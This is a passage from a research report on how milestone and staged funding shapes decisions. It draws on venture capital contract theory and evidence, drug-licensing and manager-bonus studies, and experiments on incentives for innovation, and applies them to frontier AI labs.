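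The investor accepts this loss because a longer deadline would force it to pay the founder more. In the example, she gets about $130 million if she succeeds immediately, and the reward falls steadily to $50 million at the deadline. If closer supervision halved what she could gain by diverting the money, the best deadline would lengthen to eleven and a half months and the chance of success would rise to 90%.

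Green and Taylor then add a second stage, so the project needs two breakthroughs, and only the founder can see whether she has made the first. Investors in technical work often face this problem. In a 2006 survey that Green and Taylor cite, 86% of software practitioners said they had encountered false project reports.

A single deadline works badly here. A founder who has made neither breakthrough has less than a 2% chance of making both in time with one month left, and about a 0.5% chance with two weeks left. Halving the time halves what she can gain by diverting money, but it cuts her chance of finishing by about three quarters. So at some point before the deadline, she gives up and diverts whatever money is left. The investor could dismiss any founder who hasn't made the first breakthrough by then, but such a founder would falsely claim to have made it.

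The best contract gets an honest answer in the following way:

1. The investor guarantees funding until a soft deadline, and asks for no reports before then.
2. At the soft deadline, it asks the founder whether she has made the first breakthrough.
3. If she says yes, she gets a fixed and fairly short time to finish. If she doesn't finish, the funding ends.
4. If she says no, she goes on probation. The investor keeps paying, but may cancel the project at any moment, with the same chance of doing so each day.
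5. If she reports the breakthrough during probation, she gets the same fixed time to finish.

If the fixed time is six months, the investor sets the chance of cancellation so that probation also lasts six months on average when no breakthrough comes. A founder without a breakthrough gains nothing by falsely claiming one, because the six months of money she could divert are worth no more to her than probation. A founder who has made the breakthrough prefers to say so, because she needs only one more and would rather have a guaranteed six months than risk early cancellation. Cancellation has to be random because a founder who knew the date would give up as it approached.

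Few real investors could follow this contract exactly. Green and Taylor assume that the investor can commit to every term, including cancelling at random a project that it knows to be good. They also assume that the founder has no money and cares about success only for the pay, that nobody minds waiting, and that everyone can see when the project is finished. They note that if the founder could not divert funds and hard work were merely unpleasant, the investor could get the ideal result without cancelling good projects.

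They know of no funder that announces random deadlines, though they note that American research agencies are vague about what happens to grant holders who report late. Feng, Westerfield and colleagues study projects that can suffer setbacks near the end. Here too, the sponsor does best to choose partly at random between cancelling the project and extending it, so a project can run far over schedule and still be cancelled. A sponsor who can't commit to leaving the choice to chance gives the contractor more time.

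Bargaining power also affects how long funding lasts. Green and Taylor find that the soft deadline is longest in the contract that is best for the founder and shortest in the one that is best for the investor. Where experts are scarce and money is plentiful, as in frontier AI, they would expect longer guaranteed funding and more completed projects.

### What venture capitalists do

In practice, investors seldom write milestones into a contract, and when they do, they prefer conditions that are easy to check. About 15% of the American financings that Kaplan and Strömberg studied in 2003 held back some of the money. In 8.9% of all the financings, its release depended on an action, such as hiring an executive or getting the board to approve a business plan. It depended on financial results in 4.2% and on other results, such as a patent, in 3.3%. Some contracts had more than one kind of condition.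 This fits the theory quite well, since an investor can confirm a hire far more easily than progress in research.

Most staging happens between funding rounds rather than within them. The standard evidence comes from Gompers, who treats each new round as a check on the company. He finds that these checks come closer together in industries with high market-to-book ratios, heavy research spending or few physical assets. The market-to-book ratio compares a company's value to investors with the value of its assets in the accounts, and is high when investors are paying mainly for future growth. Gompers interprets all three measures as signs that a founder could more easily misuse the money.

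Later work only partly confirms this. Kaplan and Strömberg found no significant effect for any of Gompers's three measures in their 2003 data, although they suggest their smaller sample may explain this. The founder's record mattered more, with founders who had already taken a company public, or sold one to a public company, going about four months longer before they needed another round.

Kaplan and Strömberg (2004), in *Characteristics, Contracts, and Actions*, went on to examine what investors were worried about when they staged. They read the internal memos in which 11 venture capital firms had weighed up 67 investments between 1987 and 1999. The median investment was a commitment of $6.0 million, and the median payment at closing was $4.8 million. They sorted the risks in the memos into three groups:

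- Internal risks, which the founder knows more about than the investor, such as the quality of the managers.
- External risks, which neither side controls, such as competition or the size of the market.
- Execution risks, such as a technology that may prove very hard to build.

Other things equal, each additional internal risk listed in a memo went with 8 to 12 percentage points more of the round's money depending on milestones. External risks had no clear effect on milestones, but each additional one brought the next round forward by about two months. Kaplan and Strömberg suggest that external risk may make the option to abandon a project more valuable, as in the $10 million example. Venture capitalists seem to use written milestones when they are unsure of the founder and short rounds when they are unsure of conditions outside the company. Because the sample is small, the overall pattern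 deserves more weight than the exact sizes of the effects.

The evidence for Neher's account is mixed. If investors staged mainly because founders might walk out, they should stage more when execution is difficult, since the project then depends heavily on the founder's skill. Kaplan and Strömberg found no significant link between execution risk and staging. Instead, investors increased the proportion of the founder's shares that she would earn only by staying, by about 12 to 16 percentage points for each additional execution risk.

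Meng (2023), in *Friends versus Funding*, reaches a different conclusion. A founder who could easily get another job can make a more convincing threat to leave. Meng finds that investors stage more when founders have better opportunities elsewhere, and presents this as the first empirical support for the hold-up explanation. The two results are compatible if investors care more about how easily a founder could leave than about how difficult the project is.

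Investors also appear to rely less on staging when they can learn about a company in other ways. *The causes and consequences of venture capital stage financing* (Tian, 2011) finds that investors located farther from a company use more rounds, closer together, with less money in each. *Ethnic Ties in US Venture Capital Stage Financing* (Ding, 2018) finds that investors who share an ethnic background with the founder use fewer rounds, farther apart, with more money in each. This difference is greater when the investor is in another city or lacks expertise in the industry, where a personal connection would be most useful as a source of information.

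### Telling the effect of staging from the effect of risk

Riskier companies get their money in smaller instalments, and they also fail more often. A simple comparison of failure rates could therefore make staging look harmful even if it helped every company. The studies handle this problem differently, and some try only to explain why investors stage, which is easier than showing how staging affects companies.

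Gompers relies on industry-wide characteristics such as research spending, which one company's financing can't change, so he avoids mistaking an effect of financing for a cause. But industries differ in many other ways, any of which could also affect how often companies raise money.

In their 2003 study, Kaplan and Strömberg compare contracts while controlling for the company's industry, location and venture capital firm, but they don't try to measure whether milestones improved results. Their 2004 study deals with risk more directly because it uses memos in which investors recorded their fears before the outcome was known. It also adjusts for how attractive the investment looked overall. But the memos may not include everything that mattered, especially since some are only two pages long.

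Tian uses the distance between investor and company, which doesn't itself make the company riskier. But investors decide which distant companies to back. They may choose only unusually promising ones, or avoid those that need close attention. Meng's method depends less on investors' choices. It uses state-level differences in non-compete agreements as an outside influence on a founder's other opportunities. These agreements limit her freedom to work for a competitor.

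New airline routes offer another way around the problem, since an airline is unlikely to open a route because of one start-up. Kang, Li and Oh (2021) study routes between the cities of investors who back companies together. They find that investors who are closer together stage less intensively, and that the companies they back are more likely to end in a successful sale or listing. Good results evidently don't require heavy staging, at least where investors can coordinate easily.

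In *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring*, Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend study new airline routes that shortened the trip between investors and companies they had already backed. Because the investments came before the routes, the investors can't have picked the companies for their convenient flights. Almost 90% of the venture capitalists in their survey said that direct flights increased their contact with companies, and greater involvement on site led to more innovation and more successful exits. This is good evidence that monitoring is valuable, but only indirect evidence about staging, which is one of several ways to monitor a company.

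Bergemann and Hege's central prediction, that funding ends too early, is harder to test than any of this. A company that loses its funding rarely gets to show what it would have achieved, so it is hard to tell whether its investors stopped too soon or were right to stop.

### Investors who are also suppliers or rivals

Most of these theoretical models have one investor, who cares only about financial returns. Frontier labs have many investors, and some of the largest also sell them chips or cloud computing. Google and Amazon build AI models that compete with those of the labs they fund. Each difference makes part of the theory less applicable to frontier labs.

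When a company can choose among investors, it is harder for any one of them to stop a project. In ordinary venture capital, an existing investor who refuses to continue sends a bad signal to everyone else, so the threat of refusal gives that investor power over the founder. Hong and Mella-Barral, in *Informational Hold-Up by Venture Capital Syndicates*, argue that investors with different levels of skill form syndicates partly to weaken this signal. A frontier lab's investors differ even more. Outsiders would learn less from a cloud company's refusal to invest, because it might have commercial reasons that have little to do with the lab's prospects. This protects the lab from unreasonable demands, but it also makes reasonable demands harder to enforce.

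Investors who are also suppliers may keep paying when others would stop. In the earlier example, the project costs $40 million and then $60 million. After bad news it is worth only $40 million, so an ordinary investor won't make the second payment. But if the investor makes chips, and the lab will spend $50 million of that payment on chips that cost $20 million to produce, the investor gets $40 million from the project and $30 million in profit on the chips. It gains $10 million by paying the $60 million. The abandonment option has no value for this investor, because it would pay whatever the news.

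That calculation assumes the supplier couldn't have sold the same chips to someone else. If chips are scarce, it would have made the $30 million anyway, and it has the same reason to stop paying as any other investor. The incentive to keep paying is therefore strongest when suppliers have spare capacity, which may be when demand for AI is disappointing. A similar interest in the lab as a customer could explain why Amazon apparently bought some of its remaining OpenAI shares earlier than its contract required.

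A competitor's reasons for investing can also disappear without any change at the lab. *The Life Cycle of Corporate Venture Capital*, by Song Ma, found that large companies tended to set up divisions to invest in start-ups after their own innovation had weakened. They chose start-ups that worked on similar technology but knew different things, absorbed some of what the start-ups had learned, and closed the divisions once their own innovation recovered. If Google or Amazon behaved like this, success with their own models would make them less interested in funding Anthropic, however well Anthropic was doing. But both also earn money from Anthropic as a customer, which gives them a reason to keep investing that many of the companies in Ma's study may have lacked.

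A lab whose investor is also a rival has good reason to want a written milestone. The rival can decline to join a new round for any reason, including a wish to see the lab run short of money, but a milestone contract obliges it to pay once the lab reaches the target. Choosing the target is harder, because Green and Taylor's contract relies on the founder reporting technical progress from the soft deadline onwards, and a lab would be reluctant to tell a competitor about a research breakthrough. Revenue and installed computing capacity reveal less, which may be one reason they appear so often in the labs' contracts.

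Neher's problem also changes because the supplier can make threats too. A lab's researchers are hard to replace and could leave with what they know. But if the lab rents its computers, its supplier already owns the equipment and could demand better terms before delivering more. Anthropic has some protection because it buys from several cloud companies, though moving a large amount of work between them would take time.

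Investors in frontier labs have also given up some of the other tools that venture capitalists use alongside staging. In Kaplan and Strömberg's 2003 sample, investors who controlled the board and the votes were also more likely to hold back money. The large companies that fund Anthropic have little say over its board, so they can't easily replace its managers, which is one of the remedies in Hege and Bergemann's model. Their main remaining tool is the threat to withhold money, which is weak if the lab could raise money elsewhere.

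Investor control could help or hurt safety work. In these models, a founder diverts money whenever she spends it on something the investor didn't want. Green and Taylor's examples include a scientist who funds a pet project outside the terms of a grant. Safety research that an investor doesn't value would also count as diversion. A lab whose investors have little control over it is freer to pay for such research, but also to spend the money on a larger training run.

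## What have milestone payments done to decisions in drug development?

Drug companies often pay smaller firms by milestone, and clinical trials leave a public record of which drugs went ahead and how they turned out. That record suggests that paying people to move drugs forward leads them to put weaker drugs into trials, but the best evidence for this comes from managers' bonuses rather than contracts between companies. Several other patterns that look like effects of milestones are more likely to have other causes, such as managers' attachment to their only product.

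### From the first trial to the last payment

A new drug normally goes through three phases of trials in people before its developer asks the FDA for permission to sell it:

- Phase I tests whether the drug is safe, usually in a small group of healthy volunteers. Cancer trials use patients instead.
- Phase II tests whether the drug works and at what dose, in up to a few hundred patients with the disease.
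- Phase III tests benefit and safety again in a much larger group, sometimes thousands of patients.

Da Rin, Larson and Testoni (2025), in *Firm Boundaries and Incentives*, cite average costs of about $30 million for phase I, $70 million for phase II and $310 million for phase III. They also cite an analysis of 9,704 projects between 2011 and 2020, in which 52% of drugs in phase I passed, as did 29% in phase II and 58% in phase III. Regulators approved 91% of those that reached the final review. At these rates, a drug entering phase I has about an 8% chance of approval.

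Few small companies can pay for all of this, so many license their drugs to large ones. The large company pays a fee at signing for the right to develop and sell the drug. It then owes further sums as the drug advances through trials, wins approval and reaches sales targets. It rarely pays all of them, as BioSpace's *Pharmas Turn to Licensing Deals as Risky Science Rises* explains. Many licences also give the small company a royalty, or share of sales.

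Only 6% of the $221.1 billion in drug licensing deals announced in the first three quarters of 2026 was upfront cash, according to J.P. Morgan. In deals for early-stage drugs, upfront fees and development milestones made up a larger share of the total value in 2025 than before, according to the law firm Goodwin's *2025 Year in Review* (2026).

The announced value of a licence can be far from what the small company should expect to receive, as the invented example in the table shows. The probabilities are as of the day of signing.

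| Payment | Amount | Chance | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| At signing | $20 million | 1 | $20 million |
| Start of phase II | $30 million | 0.6 | $18 million |
| Approval | $100 million | 0.1 | $10 million |
| Total | $150 million | | $48 million |

In the press release, this would be a $150 million deal, but it is worth $48 million on average. If phase II is two years away and approval is ten, and the small company discounts future money at 10% a year, the wait lowers that value to about $39 million.

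The table also shows that the small company has most reason to care about starting phase II. The approval payment is more than three times as large, but the phase II payment is worth nearly twice as much on average. Yet starting phase II proves much less about the drug than approval does, because a company can choose to start the trial.

### How much of the promised money arrives

SRS Acquiom, a US company that represents the former shareholders of businesses after a takeover, regularly publishes figures on milestones paid. The figures cover only deals the company has worked on. They include acquisitions, in which a buyer takes over the whole business and owes its old shareholders more if its drugs succeed, but not licences. SRS Acquiom also sells services to shareholders who hope to collect, so it gains if they worry about not getting paid.

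SRS Acquiom's 2025 study includes 128 drug company takeovers in which at least one milestone had come due by the middle of that year. Those deals had 609 such milestones. According to Fierce Biotech's *Average biopharma biobucks decline, while upfront deal payments rise*, buyers had paid for 136 of them, or 22%. The companies had missed 443, and 30 were still pending. In 45% of the deals, the sellers had received no milestone money. The success rate was higher in earlier studies, at 31% to 34% between 2017 and 2021.

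In dollar terms, buyers had paid $6.5 billion of the $34.8 billion that had come due, or 19%. The headline figure in BioSpace's *Just 9.5% of Life Sciences M&A Milestones Have Been Paid Since 2008* is lower because it includes milestones that are not yet due, as well as makers of medical devices and diagnostic tests. Most of the money paid went to the ten most successful deals. The largest sums were at stake in Phase III, with $1.5 billion paid and $12.1 billion missed.

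Ordinary scientific failure is enough to produce a low payment rate like SRS Acquiom's, so such a rate doesn't show that anyone behaved badly. In the invented licence, the two conditional payments total $130 million but are worth $28 million on average, or 22%. Some buyers may also have dropped promising drugs to avoid paying, as sellers sometimes allege in disputes, but these totals don't measure how often this happens.

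### Who decides whether a weak drug goes on

A milestone can push a drug forward or hold it back, depending on who makes the decision. Suppose phase I has gone badly under the same licence. The drug's remaining prospects are worth $10 million and a small phase II trial would cost $25 million, so running the trial would waste $15 million.

If the small company makes the decision and pays for the trial, it spends $25 million and collects $30 million for starting, so it comes out $5 million ahead even if the drug never earns anything more. If the large company decides, it must pay $55 million for the trial and the milestone, so it stops. Even if the drug's prospects were worth $40 million, enough to justify the $25 million trial, the large company would stop unless the small company agreed to a smaller payment.

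A frontier lab is in the small company's position because it both directs the research and receives the money. The most relevant studies of drug development are therefore those in which the people who decide whether to continue a project also gain from continuing it.

Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, studied 235 cancer drugs that entered phase I between 1990 and 2002, all sponsored by publicly traded companies. They compared 139 drugs from mature companies with 96 from early-stage companies, defined as those with annual revenue below $30 million. Most early-stage companies had only one or two drugs in development. The last column of the table shows the early-stage companies with at least $30 million in cash.

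| | Mature companies | Early-stage companies | Early-stage companies with more cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I drugs that entered phase II within two years | 45.3% | 61.4% | 75.6% |
| Phase II patients whose tumours shrank | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Phase II drugs that entered phase III within three years | 34.9% | 13.6% | 3.2% |

The early-stage companies took more drugs into phase II than the mature companies did, and their drugs did worse there. Among drugs that had moved to phase II within two years, the FDA eventually approved 8.5% of those from early-stage companies and 28.6% of those from mature ones.

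Guedj and Scharfstein explain this with a simple decision rule. A company acting purely in its shareholders' interest would start phase II if

p₂X − I₂ ≥ A

where p₂ is the chance that phase II succeeds, X is what the drug would then be worth, I₂ is the cost of the trial, and A is what the company could get for the drug if it stopped. The managers of a company with one drug also lose something personal if they stop, such as their jobs or the value of what they know about that drug. Call this b. They go ahead if

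p₂X − I₂ + b ≥ A

so they accept drugs with a lower chance of success. Managers of a company with twenty drugs have less reason to favour any one of them.

A milestone payment for starting phase II would add to the left side of the rule, as b does, so either one could produce the results in the table. Guedj and Scharfstein have some evidence that helps to tell them apart. Of the early-stage companies' drugs, 62.5% were part of an alliance with a large drug company, which typically makes payments to fund the trials. These drugs were about as likely to enter phase II as the ones the companies developed alone. If the companies pushed weak drugs forward mainly because of payments from partners, the drugs in alliances should have advanced more often.

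This doesn't rule out an effect, since a large partner's payments might encourage progress while its vetoes stop the weakest drugs, and these effects could cancel out. But companies' attachment to their only product looks like the better explanation. A shortage of cash doesn't fit the evidence, because the companies with the most cash advanced the most drugs and got the worst results. These companies needed milestone payments least and could most easily continue without raising more money from investors.

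Another possible explanation is that small companies were choosing riskier drugs with larger potential payoffs, but Guedj and Scharfstein's evidence points against it. Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou (2021), in *Missing Novelty in Drug Development*, find that drug companies develop more novel drugs after an unexpected gain in wealth, and that novel drugs are less likely to win approval but have more valuable patents. Cash-rich companies could therefore fail more often because they pursue riskier but potentially more valuable drugs. However, Guedj and Scharfstein got much the same results after allowing for each drug's novelty and market size. The early-stage companies' successes were also smaller, with average first-year sales of $12.7 million against $99.7 million for mature companies, although only seven of the early-stage companies' drugs had reached the market.

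Milestones alone also don't easily explain the large companies' behaviour. In the invented licence, having to pay the milestone made the large company quicker to stop. But Guedj and Scharfstein cite earlier work by Guedj, which found that mature companies were more likely to move a drug into phase II if they were developing it with an early-stage partner than if it was their own. One likely reason is that a contract with a partner makes a project harder to cancel.

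### Paying managers for progress

Da Rin and colleagues come closer to testing the effect of the payment itself. They studied bonuses that large drug companies paid their managers for meeting research goals, such as moving a set number of drugs into the next phase of trials. The share of companies in their sample with such a scheme rose from 14% in 2000 to 69% in 2020. On average, about a quarter of managers' variable pay depended on research goals. At Amgen in 2020, 30% of executives' annual bonus depended on research goals, including 10% for advancing early-stage drugs.

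Da Rin and colleagues studied 3,802 projects between 2006 and 2020 at 42 of the world's 50 largest drug companies, comparing drugs that a company had invented with drugs it had licensed from others. The company controlled the trials in both cases, but the researchers expected the bonuses to distort decisions about its own drugs more, because managers examine a drug closely before licensing it and usually owe its inventor a milestone payment when they move it forward.

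They then asked whether the gap between the two groups changed when a company introduced bonuses. This helps rule out many other explanations, such as a general decline in the company's research management, which should hurt its licensed drugs as well. The analysis also controls for disease, drug type, company and year, and compares companies that introduced bonuses with companies that never did.

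In phase II, bonuses were associated with a lower success rate for a company's own drugs compared with its licensed ones. In phases I and III, they made no difference or helped. Da Rin and colleagues attribute this difference between phases to how much the research team knows that others don't. Before phase I, the company has to give the FDA standard safety data from laboratory and animal tests. Before phase III, it has results from phase II patients and meets the FDA to discuss them. The decision to start phase II depends more on the team's own judgement of limited evidence, so a manager who wants the bonus can more easily approve a doubtful drug.

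Drug companies have noticed the problem themselves. Hal Barron, then head of research at GSK, said, "If you reward progression, you will get progression." AstraZeneca researchers reviewed 28 of the company's drugs that had failed in phase II because they didn't work, and found that five had entered the phase on weak evidence. They suggested that annual targets for the number of drugs moved forward might be to blame.

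Overall, 13.6% of licensed drugs succeeded, compared with 5.3% of the companies' own, partly because the companies chose well which drugs to license. Outside analysts already rated the licensed drugs as more likely to win approval when the companies bought them. But companies with bonuses did not choose noticeably better than companies without them, so selection can't easily explain why the gap was wider where managers had bonuses. The advantage of licensed drugs may also be less general than these figures suggest. *A breath of fresh air* (Arora et al., 2009) reviews earlier research in which some studies found that licensed drugs did better and others found that they did worse.

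Two doubts remain. Companies chose when to introduce bonuses, and some may have done so because they expected trouble specific to their own drugs. A lower success rate also doesn't prove that the extra trials were wasteful. If a company tests 30 drugs instead of 20 and six succeed instead of five, its success rate falls from 25% to 20%, but patients get one more drug. Even so, this is the best available evidence that a reward for reaching the next stage, and not just a shortage of money or a lack of other products, can lower the standard for getting there.

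### Keeping researchers on the paid project

A company that pays for research may worry more about researchers using its money for something else than about weak drugs. *Contractibility and the Design of Research Agreements* (Lerner and Malmendier, 2010) examines how contracts deal with this. In its model, when the two sides can't specify the research well enough for a contract to be enforceable, the best contract gives the company the option to end the agreement and, if it does, broad rights to the research.

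Suppose a research firm could gain $5 million by moving staff from a project that a drug company funds to one of the firm's own. If the drug company ended the agreement, the research firm would lose rights worth $12 million. Moving the staff isn't worthwhile if the chance of being caught and cut off is above about 42% (5 ÷ 12). The drug company must also lose something by ending the agreement, or it could cancel a good project just to take the rights.

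Lerner and Malmendier tested the model on 580 biotechnology research agreements (584 in the working paper). Paying companies were more likely to be entitled to end the agreement and take broad rights when the parties could not name a lead drug in advance. Lerner and Malmendier also examined the research firm's finances and abilities and the type of company paying. They conclude that worries about diverted effort explain the pattern better than general uncertainty about the project's quality.

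The study shows what drug companies feared and how they protected themselves, but not whether researchers under such contracts actually diverted less. It covers the right to stop a project rather than the effect of milestones, though it does suggest when milestones are hard to use. Companies can tie a payment to a named drug entering phase II, but an agreement to explore a new area of biology has no comparable event to tie a payment to. Much of a frontier lab's research is closer to the exploratory kind, so an investor worried about how the lab spent its time might get more from a right to stop a project than from a research milestone.

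### Hurried deals and suspicious results

Hermosilla (2021), in *Rushed Innovation*, finds that large drug companies license more drugs in the year after one of their own fails in phase III. Licensing a drug normally takes long planning, so a deal made within a year is hurried. Drugs licensed within a year of a failure were about 10% less likely to reach the market than the other licensed drugs in the data, according to Hermosilla's summary in ACRP's *Negative Shocks May Hit Twice in Pharmaceutical Development* (2020).

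Milestone payments are an unlikely cause. The company in a hurry was the buyer, which pays milestones, and the pressure came from a failed trial, not a contract deadline. Hermosilla suggests that rushed negotiations left gaps in the contracts that led to friction between the partners, or that the buyers checked the drugs less carefully. Another possibility is that the drugs still available at short notice were ones that other companies had turned down.

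Internal rewards might also contribute. Hermosilla writes in Pharmaceutical Executive (2020) that drug companies tend to reward heads of research partly for activity, such as the number of drugs in development, because successes are rare. A research head who has just lost a phase III drug can quickly restore that number by buying another. This resembles the problem with bonuses that Da Rin and colleagues found, but Hermosilla doesn't test this hypothesis.

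High stakes could also affect the results companies report. For *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results*, Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020) collected 12,621 P values from 4,977 phase II and phase III trials in ClinicalTrials.gov, a US public registry. A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the drug were no better than the treatment it was tested against. By convention, a result is statistically significant if its P value is below 5%.

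Adda and colleagues found no unusual cluster of results just past the 5% significance threshold, as there should be if companies were adjusting disappointing results to pass. But in phase III trials by smaller companies, the number of results jumped at the threshold and stayed high beyond it, which suggests that some companies had left out results that fell short. There was no such jump for secondary outcomes, which matter less for approval.

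Adda and colleagues then looked at why significant results were so much more common in phase III than in phase II. In trials by drug companies, the share rose from 45.7% to 70.6%. In trials by universities, government agencies and others outside the industry, it hardly changed. An innocent explanation is that companies drop drugs that do badly in phase II, so phase III contains better drugs. To measure how much this explains, Adda and colleagues took the following steps:

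1. They read the phase II trial plans to identify each drug, and looked for later phase III trials of the same drug for the same disease.
2. They estimated how the chance of continuing depended on the phase II result.
3. They used those chances to predict what the phase III results should look like if companies only dropped weak drugs.
4. They compared the prediction with the results that companies actually reported.

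For the ten largest companies, the share of significant results rose by 21.9 percentage points between the phases, and dropping weak drugs explained all but 3.4 points. For smaller companies, the share rose by 25.8 points, and dropping weak drugs left 18.4 points unexplained. Smaller companies also continued development more often after poor phase II results, much like the early-stage companies in Guedj and Scharfstein's study.

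The unexplained part isn't proof of misconduct, because it is calculated on the assumption that a drug will do about as well in phase III as in a similar phase II trial. Phase III trials are usually larger, which makes a real benefit easier to detect. But that should be true for large companies too, so trial size could explain the difference between small and large companies only if small companies enlarged their trials by more.

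The study also doesn't show that milestones were responsible. Adda and colleagues grouped companies by size, not by whether they had a milestone to collect. Small companies may have more to gain from approval of a single drug, and less reputation to lose if they are caught hiding a result. A better test would compare companies of similar size with and without a payment that depended on the trial.

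### Where the comparison with AI labs holds and where it fails

The drug evidence applies best to milestones that a lab could reach by its own decision, such as launching a new model, much as a drug company can decide to start a phase II trial. A lab could launch a model early to collect a payment, just as a manager can approve a weak drug to collect a bonus. Google's revenue targets for Anthropic are harder to meet this way because customers also have to buy what Anthropic launches. None of the labs' published milestones clearly rewards a launch alone.

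In the study of bonuses, Da Rin and colleagues found a problem where managers' own pay depended on progress, which suggests that how AI labs pay their managers matters too. An investor's target would probably have a stronger effect at a lab that tied managers' bonuses to it than at one where only the finance department thought about it. This difference can't be learned from the labs' contracts with investors, because two labs with identical milestones could pay their managers differently.

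Guedj and Scharfstein's results are harder to apply to frontier AI labs. A lab depends on one family of models, so its leaders might be as reluctant to abandon a disappointing approach as the managers of a company with one drug. But OpenAI and Anthropic earn billions of dollars a year, far above the $30 million cutoff for an early-stage company, and they can usually fix or replace a model without closing down. The lesson about cash applies more easily, because a lab with plenty of money has less need to convince outsiders before continuing.

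The comparison between drug and AI milestones fails most clearly on safety. A drug can't trigger an approval payment until the FDA has accepted evidence that it works and is safe enough, so the company paying the milestone gets safety evidence even if the contract never mentions safety. An AI lab can meet a revenue or data-centre milestone by selling access to a model or putting a gigawatt of chips into service, without anyone independent having judged the model safe. An AI investor that copied a biotech contract would therefore have to add a requirement for independent review of safety evidence.

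Even in drug development, the regulator's involvement varies, and the bonuses did their harm at the start of phase II, when outsiders had the least evidence to examine. Outside scrutiny just before a milestone may do more to stop bonuses from distorting the decision than scrutiny at the end. This is an inference, since no drug company randomly chose which decisions outsiders would review.

Testing is also easier for a drug because the product stays the same. Patients in phase III take the same molecule that volunteers took in phase I, even if the dose has changed. An AI lab may retrain a model after testing it, connect it to new software or change its instructions, and any of these could make the earlier results out of date. A milestone for passing a safety test would have to specify which version must pass and which changes would require another test. But a lab can often correct a fault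 it finds, whereas a drug company can't remove a side effect from a molecule without changing the drug.

Finally, the company that pushes a weak drug forward bears most of the loss. If the drug fails in phase II, the company loses what it spent on the trial. A few hundred patients may have suffered side effects or missed a better treatment, but they agreed to take part, and the drug would have had to pass phase III and FDA review before it was sold. An AI lab that releases a dangerous model too early may lose less than the people it harms, who may not be its customers.

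## Does milestone funding make a lab take more risk?

Milestone funding can affect three kinds of risk. Technical risk is the chance that a research approach won't work. Financial risk is the chance that the lab runs short of money. Risk to outsiders is the chance that the lab's models harm people who had no say in building them. A lab can take a large technical risk without endangering anyone, for example by spending a year on a new kind of model that never works. It may also endanger a great many people while taking little technical risk, if it uses a proven method to build a model that is very good at breaking into computer networks.

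Milestones can raise or lower technical risk, depending mainly on whether the lab expects its usual methods to reach the target. The lab bears more financial risk than if it were paid in full upfront, because it might miss the target. It bears less than if it raised money in successive rounds, because the investor must pay if the lab succeeds, even if markets have fallen. The payment usually doesn't depend on risk to outsiders, so that risk rises or falls as a side effect of the plan the lab chooses.

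### Gambling on a target

Suppose an investor will pay a lab $30 million if its next model scores at least 80 on a test. The lab has a steady plan that is certain to score 75, and a riskier plan with a 40% chance of scoring 85 and a 60% chance of scoring 50. The riskier plan has a lower average score, 64, but it earns the lab $12 million on average (0.4 × $30 million), while the steady plan earns nothing. Scoring 50 instead of 75 doesn't reduce the lab's payment, since both scores miss the target.

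If the steady plan gave 82, the lab would collect the full $30 million for certain and have no reason to gamble. The same contract can therefore encourage a lab to take more risk if its steady plan would fall just short of the target, and less if that plan would just pass it.

Now suppose the gamble also has a 2% chance of doing $1 billion of damage to other people. The expected harm is $20 million, which is more than the lab expects to earn. A lab that considers only its own money will gamble anyway. Legal liability might not stop it, because a lab with only $100 million can't pay more than $100 million in damages, so its expected loss from a lawsuit is just $2 million. The lab would turn down the gamble if it cared about $1 of harm to strangers more than 60% as much as about losing $1 itself.

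The lab gambles because the payment is all or nothing. If the investor paid $1 million for each point above 50, up to $30 million, the steady plan would earn $25 million and the gamble would still earn only $12 million. Some venture contracts now allow part payment for a near miss, which reduces the incentive to gamble in the same way.

### Why staging can make researchers too cautious

Economists who study innovation often worry instead that researchers paid by results will stick to what they know. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models a researcher who can repeat a familiar method, try a new one or do nothing. The new method is less likely to succeed at first, but one success makes it the better choice from then on.

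Whether milestone funding makes a lab take more risk depends heavily on when the investor pays. In an invented example, a lab's familiar method succeeds in half of the years it is used. There is a 35% chance that a new method always works and a 65% chance that it never does. The lab can try the new method for a year and return to the familiar one if it fails. The table shows the lab's expected earnings over two years if an investor pays $100 million for each success that counts.

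| What the investor pays for | Familiar method | New method first |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the first year only | $50 million | $35 million |
| Success in each year | $100 million | $102.5 million |
| Success in each year, but funding ends if the first year fails | $75 million | $70 million |
| Success in the second year only | $50 million | $67.5 million |

Trying the new method produces slightly more successes over the two years. But a lab with an early milestone will choose the familiar method. So will a lab that loses its funding after one bad year, because it would have no second year to return to what works. If the investor pays only for second-year success, the lab does much better by trying the new method, since it loses nothing if the first year fails.

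The contract Manso finds best for encouraging new methods pays nothing for early success. It pays a researcher who fails and then succeeds more than one who succeeds and then fails. It may even pay for an early failure, if that is better evidence than two successes in a row that the researcher tried something new. Manso's summary, *Incentives for Innovation* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2008), gives academic tenure as an existing arrangement that protects people who fail.

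In the model, the threat of ending a project discourages researchers from doing nothing but also pushes them towards the familiar method. The push towards familiar methods seems likely to matter more at a frontier lab, where idleness is probably not the main worry.

Manso also finds that a series of short contracts can't encourage new methods as well as one long contract, and sometimes can't encourage them at all. An investor who can promise only this year's pay must choose between rewarding early success, which favours the familiar method, and rewarding early failure, which favours doing nothing. Implicit staging closely resembles a series of short contracts. A lab with a written milestone three years away and guaranteed funding until then could therefore be freer to experiment than one that must impress new investors every year. The deadlines that Kaplan and Strömberg found in venture contracts,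 usually 12 to 18 months, may be too short to give a lab that freedom.

Permission to fail may not be enough to make a team take more risk. Manso describes a team at Bank of America that tested new ideas in 25 branches. The bank set the team a target failure rate of 30%, but only 10% of its experiments failed in the first year. The team's leader said the team was still trying to win the bank's acceptance and that too many failures would prevent this.

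### A lemonade stand that could close early

*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) tested the theory in experiments with 379 people, most of whom ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds. In a letter, the previous manager recommended a recipe that sold well in the business district. The school was the most profitable location, but anyone who moved there had to make large changes to at least two other things, such as the price and the sugar, to earn as much as they would with the old recipe.

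The researchers randomly gave people different pay schemes. The game's currency was the franc, worth one US cent.

| Pay scheme | Choices of a new location in the first ten rounds | People who ended at the school |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 51% | 40% |
| Half of the profits from the last ten rounds | 82% | 80% |
| The same, but the game ends after ten rounds if profits so far are below 800 francs | 47% | 45% |
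| The same threat, with 250 francs for anyone whose game ends early | 59% | 65% |

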